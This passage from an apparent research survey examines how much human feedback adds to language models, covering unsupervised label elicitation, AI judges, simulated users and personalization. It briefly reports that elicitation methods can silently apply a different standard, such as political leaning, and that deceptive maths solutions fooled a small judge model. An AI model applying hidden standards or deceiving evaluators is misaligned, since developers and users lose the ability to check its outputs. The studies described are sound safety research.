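D is the set of claims with their labels. For each claim, the researchers show the model all the other claims with their labels and record the log-probability it gives to the remaining claim's label. P(D), the mutual predictability, is the sum of these log-probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α, initially 50, sets the relative weight of P(D) and I(D).

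Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. Two say that honesty is more harmless than lying and the reverse, and two say that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests and the reverse. The consistency rule leaves four possible labellings. The one that favours both honesty and correct code scores highest, because a model given the label for honesty can predict the label for correct code. The rule is needed because labelling every claim "true" also makes each label easy to predict. When the researchers removed the rule, the search on comparisons of replies almost always ended in that useless solution.

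With 2,000 claims there are far too many labellings to try them all, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to one it has already labelled, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions this has caused and recalculates the score.
4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T).

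The temperature T starts at 10 and falls towards 0.01, so the search can undo early mistakes but later accepts few changes that are not improvements. On average, the search needed two to four steps per claim. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on the labels they had found. The table gives accuracy on separate test examples. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a worked solution to a school maths problem is correct. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and in Alpaca the model chooses the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The table compares these results with training on the benchmark's correct ("golden") labels for the first two tasks, and with training on crowdsourced human labels for Alpaca.

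| Task | Golden or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 78.1% (golden) | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (golden) | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 65.2% |

For the first two tasks, outside labels were almost entirely redundant. The models could evidently already tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but needed a consistent set of examples to do so reliably. They did considerably worse when Wen and colleagues made label sets that were just as accurate but had randomly placed errors, so label accuracy alone doesn't explain the result.

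ICM's advantage over human labels on Alpaca was small, about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. Each human training label came from one person, while the test labels were majority votes of four people, so some of the advantage may come from avoiding one annotator's mistakes or unusual tastes. ICM still predicted what most of the four people would prefer, which suggests that a lot of preference labelling collects opinions the model could already have worked out.

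Other researchers have looked for the ability to judge answers in a model's internal activations. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that a trained classifier can use a general language model's activations to tell good answers from bad. The classifier still has to learn which activations go with good answers, and this complicates the claim, sometimes made, that the model already contains a reward model. Finding those activations without labels is much harder. Wen and colleagues tested an older method that searches the activations using only logical consistency. It reached 67% on GSM8K verification, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, even with the best layer chosen afterwards.

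### An assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons with the company's pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They fitted a reward model to those labels and trained an assistant against it. They trained a second assistant against a reward model fitted to the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. A reward model based on the stronger Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants' answers to a standard set of prompts.

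The two assistants got similar average scores. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Rules the model knows determine whether a proof is valid but not what counts as good manners, so this result may be surprising. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for maths and code. The result also makes sense in terms of usable information. Pretraining text contains many opinions about what is polite or dangerous, but the model may not have enough computation to find a subtle error in a long program.

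Anthropic's own reward model, rather than people, scored the assistants' answers in this comparison, so the equal scores show only that the two were equally good by that model's standard. In tests of the reward models themselves, human labels produced a more accurate model on average than ICM did for Claude 4 Sonnet when both methods used 5,000 comparisons. On the two hardest test sets, most reward models did little better than guessing, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. ICM did slightly better than human labels for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, so good human labels were no less valuable for the stronger of these two models.

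The quantity of labels matters too. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM outperformed one trained on 512 human labels by 6% for Sonnet and 15.2% for Haiku. Unlabelled comparisons are easy to collect, so this is an advantage for tasks where expert judgement is scarce. People still had to write the criterion for the labels, which was whether one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other.

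### Shared standards and private ones

Wen and colleagues designed a task that their method, ICM, should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had a model write pairs of poems. Only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as better, but the instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

They say this is because the preference isn't salient, meaning that it plays no part in the model's idea of a good poem. A simpler reason, which also applies to the vegan asking about pasta, is that no method of this type could succeed without knowing whose preference to apply. If a second person hated poems about the sun, nothing available to the method would distinguish the two people. Every label that was right for one would be wrong for the other, so the method's average accuracy across the two would have to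 be 50%. Checking for coherence can't determine which preference to use, because both are coherent.

By contrast, pretraining text contains many examples of people applying a shared standard. If the model knows what most people mean by "harmless", labels that follow this meaning make one another more likely and score higher than the alternatives.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), an independent study that applied ICM to four open models, found the same strength on moral questions. On a sample of everyday moral judgements collected from the public, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, and models fine-tuned on those labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels. On a second benchmark, the smaller Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60%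 on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.

These benchmarks favour a method that looks for consensus. The second one leaves out ambiguous cases and keeps those on which annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain largely agreed. Another test used 8,094 statements that people of various groups have, or should have, some human right. ICM labels failed to affirm 4.1% of them, compared with 9.85% for ordinary chat models. But a method that labelled every statement true would get a perfect score on this test, and ICM is known to be biased towards uniform labels, so the result is weak evidence about its moral judgement.

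Even when a model shares a standard with people, it can apply a more conspicuous one instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines methods that elicit labels from a model with no supervision or with supervision only on easy examples. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. When it asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones. Naming the standard in the prompt was therefore not enough, and a developer without human labels for comparison might never notice that the model was applying a different one.

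### Coherence as a theory of self-improvement

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that several methods of improving a model without feedback have nearly the same goal. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of each answer's log-probability given the answers before it. In an idealised model, where the order of the answers makes no difference, this sum equals the log-probability of the whole set.

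In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is the choice of 35% for burgers, and ketchup is the choice of 35% for fries, but only 17.5% choose that pair. If each question is answered separately, no choice beats mustard for burgers or ketchup for fries. The most coherent pair, however, is mayonnaise on both, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74 bits, compared with −2.51 bits for mustard and ketchup. Mayonnaise on both is the best single guess at a person's complete set of tastes, but it is wrong for 70% of people.

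To find coherent answers without trying every combination, a model can repeatedly revise one answer at a time, given its current answers to the other questions. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other, is this procedure with two questions. ICM has a closely related objective, in which each label depends on all the others, not only on earlier ones.

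Their explanation of where the improvement comes from is that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They prove a guarantee for training that combines N labelled examples with a preference for coherent answers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ))/N], where G = 2B + log₂ e.

B is the number of bits needed to write down the correct answers using the model's own predictions, and it is small if the model assigns those answers a high probability as a set. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's prior knowledge. With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 71% if B is 200 bits and about 10% if B is 2,000. Actual accuracy could be much higher in both cases.

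The guarantee doesn't directly cover training with no labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining can replace the labelled examples, but offer only an informal argument. They acknowledge that the method with the best guaranteed minimum may not work best in practice, and they didn't compare it with the alternatives.

The theory predicts that self-improvement will fail when the pretrained model is unreliable on the subject. It should also fail when the unlabelled questions come from a niche that pretraining barely covered, because the questions then outnumber the relevant evidence. A third danger is over-optimisation, in which small differences between what is coherent and what people want grow with stronger optimisation.

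An experiment with a one-billion-parameter Llama model gives some support to the last prediction. The researchers ran it on 100 different sets of 100 school maths questions, and in each run the model revised its answers over 40 rounds. In the best configuration, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run, typically around the twentieth, averaged 45.9%, which suggests that many runs improved and then got worse. Some of that difference is luck, because the highest of 40 noisy scores tends to overstate accuracy. But in preliminary runs the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, until the researchers had the model draw half its revisions from its original state. They also saw text become unnatural after many rounds while still scoring well on automated benchmarks.

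Comparing answers can still reveal things that judging them one at a time does not. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard maths problems, then gave them to a judge model with only 0.6 billion weights. The judge assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it assessed each one alone. But when the researchers measured how well solutions to about five related problems supported one another, the honest ones scored higher. It isn't clear that this would work for ordinary mistakes, or for a model trained to deceive.

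Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, use a narrower definition, under which a model is coherent if it responds in the same way to different wordings of the same question. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 80% of the time for one wording and 40% for another. The smallest adjustment that makes it consistent, measured by squared distance, is to 60% for both. The total squared error falls from 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, although accuracy on the first wording gets worse. Mohri and colleagues prove that an adjustment of this kind always brings the model closer to the ideal one overall, provided that the ideal model is itself consistent. The adjustment doesn't change a model that already treats every wording alike, such as one that suggests a vegan recipe 20% of the time however people ask for pasta.

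## Whether models can predict what people will say

A model that can predict a person's feedback has little to gain from receiving it. Researchers can therefore test how much of the feedback is new to a model by having it predict what the person will say, without having to agree on what a good answer is. Models are fairly good at predicting annotators' choices, but much worse at predicting what users will write next or what a particular person will like.

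### What a forecast can show

There are two ways to calculate the conditional information in feedback. One is the reduction in uncertainty about the target T, as before. The other starts from uncertainty about the feedback F, and always gives the same result:

I(T;F | M,X,G) = H(F | M,X,G) − H(F | M,X,G,T).

The first term is how unpredictable the feedback is to someone who has the model's weights, the prompt and the outputs. The second is noise, which is how unpredictable the feedback would still be to someone who also knew what the user wanted. Noise is never negative, so feedback cannot carry more information than the first term. If a model predicts an annotator's choices between two answers with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time, learning each choice adds at most 0.47 bits on average.

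If a model can predict people's feedback, that feedback is largely redundant for the model, but a failed prediction does not settle whether the feedback contains information the model could not have inferred. The choices of an annotator who tosses a coin are completely unpredictable, yet they are pure noise. A prediction may also fail because the model did too little computation. For example, it might not predict the complaint "the code crashed" even though it could have found the crash by tracing the program.

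Asking people to make the same judgement twice shows how much of their disagreement came from mistakes. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 80 choose A. If the other 20 chose B by mistake, most of them should switch to A when asked again, and a different group of about 20 will choose B. If the same 20 people choose B again, they want something different from the other 80.

Disagreement also limits how well any model can score. In this example, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always names the popular answer matches a random person 80% of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another without any special insight. More generally, if two people agree on a fraction a of comparisons, a model that knows nothing about the individual can match one person's choices at most

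(1 + √(2a − 1))/2

of the time. The real ceiling is lower if some comparisons are easy and others are close to a coin toss.

### Predicting annotators' choices

Many recent figures come from researchers who wanted to use a model judge and first checked it against people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports this check for judgments of whether an answer broke a given rule. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports it for judgments of suggested improvements to software interfaces, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports it for judgments of how persuasive arguments are.

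| Task | Two people agree | Model judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) |
| Interface improvements | kappa 0.72 | kappa 0.59 |
| Persuasiveness | 56.0% | 72.0% (with the majority) |

The judge agreed with people on rule violations about as often as people agreed with each other. The rate of agreement between people comes from only 90 comparisons, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

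The researchers used GPT-5.5 to judge interface improvements. They had first used GPT-5.4, which reached a kappa of 0.48 against the majority of human votes and tended to be too generous. GPT-5.5 came closer to the level of agreement between experts, which they treat as the ceiling, reaching 82% of it. That figure may overstate its performance. If they also compared GPT-5.5 with the majority, it had an easier target than any single expert, because a majority is less noisy.

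People agreed about persuasiveness only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. By the formula above, no model could match an individual's choices more than about 67% of the time. The judge could reach 72.0% only because the researchers compared it with majority votes, which cancel out some of the individual variation.

Models did less well in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which compared model judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. Claude 4 Sonnet matched the experts' overall preference 50.0% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and a vote among three models matched it 69.2% of the time. Individual models agreed with the experts on 78–84% of samples about whether an answer addressed the requirements, but on only 50–66% about criteria such as clear execution, which leave more room for personal judgement.

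Disagreement among people doesn't always explain why a model judge's ratings differ from theirs. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. If a model judge's ratings differ substantially from those of annotators who agree this closely, it has probably failed to predict what they think.

Equal rates of agreement can also hide a difference that matters for training. Suppose that people and a model judge both identify the better answer 84% of the time. The people make random errors, while the judge always makes the same ones, perhaps because it favours long answers. A majority vote of five people would be right about 97% of the time, but a majority vote of five answers from the judge would still be right only 84% of the time. A reward model fitted to many human labels can similarly average out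 random errors. It can't distinguish a consistent bias towards length from a real preference for length, so it will learn the bias. People have consistent biases too, and more labels won't remove those either.

### Training on AI labels

A developer who replaces annotators with a model judge mainly wants to know whether the trained model is as good. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran an influential early comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took datasets of answer pairs that annotators had already compared, and had the language model PaLM 2 Large compare the same pairs. The model first wrote out its reasoning for summaries and helpful conversation, but not for harmless conversation. The researchers then recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better answer. Because the order of the answers affected its choice, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged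 the results.

The researchers fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 model. For summaries and helpful conversation, the table shows how often human evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model. For harmless conversation, it shows the share of answers they rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model.

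| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two models directly did not clearly prefer either. On harmlessness, the AI labels produced a better model than the human labels did. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

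The AI and human labels were less alike than the models trained on them. With the best prompt for each task, AI labels matched human ones 78% of the time for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an earlier estimate that annotators agree with each other on 73–77% of summary comparisons. But the AI had an easier task, because they tested it only on summaries about which annotators had been confident. Even on the full set, an ideal forecaster might match an individual annotator as much as 84–87% of the time.

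PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the models being trained, so these results could mean only that a large model can teach a small one. In a test of this possibility, a model of the same small size labeled the summaries. Its labels matched people's only 62.7% of the time, but evaluators preferred the resulting model to the starting one in 68% of comparisons. In another experiment, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. For helpful conversation, the judge was an exact copy of the starting model, and training on its scores produced a win rate of 66%. That is at least as good as the 64% from human labels, so the model could apparently learn from its own scores whatever it had learned from those labels.

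Lee and colleagues also trained on human and AI labels together and saw no improvement over human labels alone. The combination should have helped if each kind of label had contained much that the other lacked. However, Lee and colleagues suspect that a different training setup might show a benefit.

The experiments are strong evidence that this sort of annotation is largely replaceable. The annotators who compared summaries were judging other people's posts, so they had little private knowledge to contribute. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the messages in the conversations themselves and chose between the answers, so they may have had information about their requests that the model lacked. But they chose by general criteria, such as which answer was more informative or safer. Labels that depend more on a person's own circumstances might be harder to replace.

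Later work supports the same conclusion for similar tasks. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), finds that AI feedback can match human feedback for summaries and dialogue. The assistant that Wen and colleagues trained without human preference labels also performed about as well as its counterpart trained with them. According to a 2025 textbook with the same title as the review, developers first used model judges to label comparisons, and later also to evaluate finished models and score answers against rubrics. The review says it is still unclear how the judges' biases affect the models trained on their feedback. It describes 2026 work that tries to correct these biases by combining many AI labels with a small number of good human ones.

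### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

If a model can predict most annotators' choices, a developer could save money by paying people only for the rest. This requires finding the comparisons that the model gets wrong without already having the human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a method for this at Microsoft:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison in the dataset.
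2. The developer fits a reward model to those labels and calculates, for each comparison, the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected.
3. A large positive difference means the label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right. A large negative difference means the label contradicts the pattern, so the developer reverses it.
4. People label some of the comparisons in between, starting next to the reversed ones, where GPT-4o is least reliable.
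5. The developer fits a new reward model to the human labels, each repeated several times, and the AI labels that seem safe. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

Xu and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless conversations and on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They measured how often the reward model agreed with human labels on test data. For conversations, agreement rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the dataset. For summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7%. Per human label, the targeted method improved accuracy 15.9 times as much for conversations, and 5.3 times as much for summaries, as choosing the same number of comparisons at random.

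The comparisons that benefited from human labels were those where GPT-4o's label conflicted with the pattern in its other labels, or where no clear pattern applied. The method doesn't sort these comparisons by subject, so a developer can't use it to predict which topics will need human labels.

A further experiment removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the reward model's accuracy.

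| Version | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels, before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds with no human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or filtering the AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Five rounds of the full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Five rounds of relabelling without people achieved almost nothing. The reward model could find labels that were likely to be wrong, but people had to settle the doubtful ones. The human labels contained new information, but they also achieved very little when the developer simply added them to the rest, because the AI labels greatly outnumbered them.

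Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels. For conversations, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% when people had labelled everything and 49.2% when GPT-4o had. For summaries, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.2%. The researchers attribute the improvement over full human annotation to filtering out noisy labels. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, so people might not have preferred the same answers.

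The accuracy figures are also suspiciously high. After a final relabelling of the whole dataset, the reward model for summaries reached 89.6% accuracy. If annotators agree on 73–77% of such comparisons, no model should match one annotator's choices more than about 87% of the time. The labels in this experiment were therefore probably cleaner or easier to predict than ordinary annotations. A developer with noisier annotators might need people to label considerably more than 7% of the data.

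### Simulated users

Annotators choose between two answers, but users can write anything or leave the conversation. Predicting their exact words is impractical, so researchers usually have a model simulate users and compare its average behaviour with that of real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this with a test of customer-service software called τ-bench. They had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and gave the same tasks and the same AI agent to 31 simulators. For each habit, such as politeness, they scored the similarity between the simulator and people as

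100 × 2 × (the smaller rate)/(the sum of the two rates).

Zhou and colleagues scored how closely language models match the people they simulate. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. These overall scores average measures of how messages were written, how tasks turned out and how the customers rated the agent. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48 for politeness. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

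The simulators tended to supply details, such as order numbers, that real customers left out at first. When something went wrong, people wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while simulators more often suggested another approach. These differences made the agent's job easier with simulators. It succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with people.

The simulators also tended to rate the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Using a more capable model didn't reliably help. In a small trial, the researchers added a description of the known differences between simulators and people to the simulator's prompt. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, even though some of its habits became more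 lifelike.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar difference in politeness, with polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real users'. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people were playing roles and had no money at stake, so real customers might differ from simulators even more. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulators were least accurate about people who decided not to buy, whose reactions would be the most useful to a seller trying to learn what went wrong.

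However, simulated users aren't always too agreeable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. Several models received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. The table shows how often the message disputed what the assistant had written. The Claude models received about 200 of the roughly 1,800 conversations.

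| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more often when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna objected equally often whether it agreed or disagreed. Luna's reaction depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a model judge considered correct, Luna objected 16% of the time, compared with 7% for real users. When the belief was incorrect, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. Someone with a mistaken belief has no reason to object when the assistant agrees. Luna predicted these reactions poorly partly because it often used knowledge the user lacked to correct the belief it was supposed to hold.

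Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of objection closer to people's, but Luna still didn't object more often after a challenge. Huang used a model judge to identify objections, and the main comparison excludes users who left without replying. Real users left more often after a challenge, while simulators seldom left, so even an accurate imitation of the replies would miss part of how people react.

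All these studies compare averages, which a simulator could match while being wrong about each person. These simulators don't match even the averages, so they are not yet a substitute for users' own messages. The models may still have the necessary knowledge, because developers train chatbots to be polite and well informed, which makes it harder for them to play someone who is neither. Better training might improve their predictions, though Zhou and colleagues tested four models built to imitate users or human-like behaviour, and all four scored below the best general-purpose models. They attribute some of these poor results to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

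### One person's taste

Predicting what people like on average is easier than predicting what one person will like. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for an earlier study. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o predicted each person's ranking from the four transcripts and the person's demographic details, values and wishes for how AI should behave.

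GPT-4o named the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People were not perfectly consistent either, as the favourite implied by their scores out of 100 matched the one they ranked first directly only 68.8% of the time. In a harder version, GPT-4o held its own conversations in the person's place before ranking the models, and its accuracy fell to 32.3%. Always naming the most popular model, which won 31.8% of people's opening choices, would probably have worked about as well.

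GPT-4o was much better at predicting average preferences than individual ones. Its rankings of the transcripts implied popularity levels for the four models that correlated at 0.99 with the real ones. However, four models make for an undemanding test, and GPT-4o still put the top two in the wrong order.

Some of the individual errors came from poor judging, not missing information. The order of the transcripts was random, yet GPT-4o ranked the first one best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. Averaging its rankings over several orders, as Lee and colleagues did, would have reduced this bias. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so a current model would probably do better than 40.1% with the same profile.

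A person's past choices should reveal more about their preferences than a description of the person does. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model on ratings from the earlier study, which had collected an average of about 46 ratings per person. One version learned from everyone's ratings, and the other also learned a short numerical code for each person. When the participants returned, they scored the first version 4.3 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale, and the second 5.8 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like, and learning about the individual added about 1.5 points.

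Putting a written profile in the prompt made the answers 3.6 points worse than using no profile. Much of this decline was because the answers became shorter. Outdated profiles probably don't explain it, since 92.0% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a similar problem with reward models. Adding a user's past interactions to the input made them worse at choosing the answer that suited that user. The paper instead has another model first turn the history into a list of what the user probably cares about, but this still leaves much room for improvement.

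These results could mean that people's tastes differ less than one might think, or that current methods are bad at learning them. Both are probably partly true. The participants' consistency was well above GPT-4o's accuracy, so there was more to learn about their tastes than GPT-4o captured. But a model trained on everyone's ratings satisfied most people nearly as well as one personalized to each of them.

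The number of judgements needed must also depend on their subject. Someone's diet may be impossible to infer from forty-six ratings of answers on politics and family life, but one message mentioning that they are vegan is enough for every later recipe. Kirk and colleagues' result averages over many such cases, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a few well-chosen judgements could help.

### Asking before answering

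When a model can't predict what someone wants, it can ask. If a user requests a pasta recipe and the model asks about dietary requirements, an honest reply provides the same information as a later complaint would have. Asking also reveals the needs of people who would have given up without complaining.

Asking first means that everyone has to answer. If 20 of 100 users are vegan, asking everyone about diet adds 100 messages. Giving a recipe without asking leads to 20 unsuitable recipes and up to 20 complaints, since some people may leave without complaining. A question is worth asking when a wrong first answer would waste a lot of time or do harm, but most people who want a recipe would probably rather just get one.

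A clarifying question can replace a complaint, but the missing information still comes from the person, before the model's answer instead of after it. Clarifying questions also help only with uncertainty that the model can detect. It can detect that diets differ and ask about them. But if it has mistakenly learned that a museum is in Lisbon, that error will not prompt a question, and the traveller's correction is the first sign of a problem.

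Researchers have used simulated users to train assistants to ask clarifying questions, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The paper also cites growing evidence that ordinary chat models imitate people poorly because their messages are too cooperative and well organised. If simulated users volunteer everything the assistant needs, as they often did in Zhou and colleagues' study, training with them does little to teach the assistant to ask questions.

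## Revising answers with and without feedback

Researchers can test whether human feedback adds anything by having a model revise the same faulty answer twice, once with the feedback and once without. This is a more direct test than predicting what people will say. If both revisions fix the fault, the model did not need the feedback to fix it. If only the revision with feedback does, the feedback supplied something the model lacked or had failed to use.

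Two studies of real conversations used this approach. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a model often did better by ignoring the user's complaint, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) found that complaints led to many more repairs. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons.

### Starting again or using the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat in which a user seemed to complain about an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, write two replacements for each answer. It wrote one after seeing only the user's request, and the other after seeing the request, the original answer and the complaint.

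A reward model then scored the answers twice, once given the request and the complaint and once given only the request. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair got the higher score.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
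| Answer using the complaint against the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Answer using the complaint against the fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The figures with the complaint hidden are the most dramatic but the least informative. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then for a vegan version. A reward model that sees only the first message has no basis for ranking the vegan recipe higher. The 48% and 44% count more against the view that feedback is useful, because the reward model was given the complaint and still slightly favoured the fresh answers.

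Even then, the reward model's input did not include the answer the user was complaining about. "Make it vegan" is understandable without that answer, but "that's wrong" means very little, so for complaints like the second, the model could not identify which replacement had fixed the problem.

The replacement that used the complaint also started from a weaker model's answer, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the other from scratch. Any mistakes or clumsy structure that GPT-4o-mini kept from the old answer would have lowered the revision's score, however useful the complaint was. Separating these effects would have required a third version, in which GPT-4o-mini revised the original answer without seeing the complaint.

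The answers that drew complaints were also not especially bad. With the complaint hidden, new answers beat the originals 86% of the time in the LMSYS conversations with complaints and 88% of the time in randomly chosen ones. One possible reason is that many of the messages counted as complaints were not complaints. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find them, and when they tested this method on conversations they had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback. In a separate tally for negative feedback alone, the figure was 30%.

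### Training on the rewritten answers

The researchers then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using rewritten answers from 20,000 conversations in each run. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 WildBench questions, which come from real users and are more than five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table gives average scores for Vicuna-7B.

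| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| LMSYS, random conversations, fresh answers | 6.37 | 28.9 |
| LMSYS, complaints, fresh answers | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| LMSYS, complaints, answers using the complaint | 6.68 | 24.5 |
| WildChat, random conversations, fresh answers | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| WildChat, complaints, fresh answers | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| WildChat, complaints, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

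Training on answers that used the complaint gave Vicuna its best scores on MT-Bench and its worst on WildBench, where it did worse than with no extra training. Mistral also scored lower on WildBench with these answers than with fresh ones (31.8 against 51.7 on the WildChat data, and 41.5 against 49.0 on the LMSYS data). On MT-Bench, using the complaints raised Mistral's score with the WildChat data (6.32 against 5.77) and made no difference with the LMSYS data.

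Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows such instructions less closely. The training method makes this explanation quite likely. The model learns to answer the original request with the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote after reading the user's complaint, so it applies what the complaint revealed about one user to everyone who makes the same request. For example, if one person asked for a pasta recipe and later mentioned being vegan, the model learns to give a vegan recipe to anyone who asks for pasta.

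This could have affected a large share of the data, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that about half of all complaints are personal, and Liu and colleagues did not filter out the personal ones.

### Planted faults

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave both versions the same starting point. For the first half of their study, they took answers to 500 difficult prompts, mainly about maths and code, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one of four kinds of fault:

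- It reversed a cause and its effect.
- It deleted a necessary detail, such as the line of code that loads a library.
- It swapped a name, number or other item for a plausible but wrong one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, such as a condition in a program.

Gemini also wrote a short, casual reply from an imagined user explaining the fix, such as "You forgot to import json." Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then each revised the faulty answers with and without this reply. A model judge checked whether each revision had fixed the planted fault, and the resolution rate is the share that did.

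| Planted fault | Gemini, no feedback | Gemini, feedback | Qwen, no feedback | Qwen, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | 86.6% | 97.2% | 52.6% | 78.9% |
| Necessary detail deleted | 85.0% | 94.9% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
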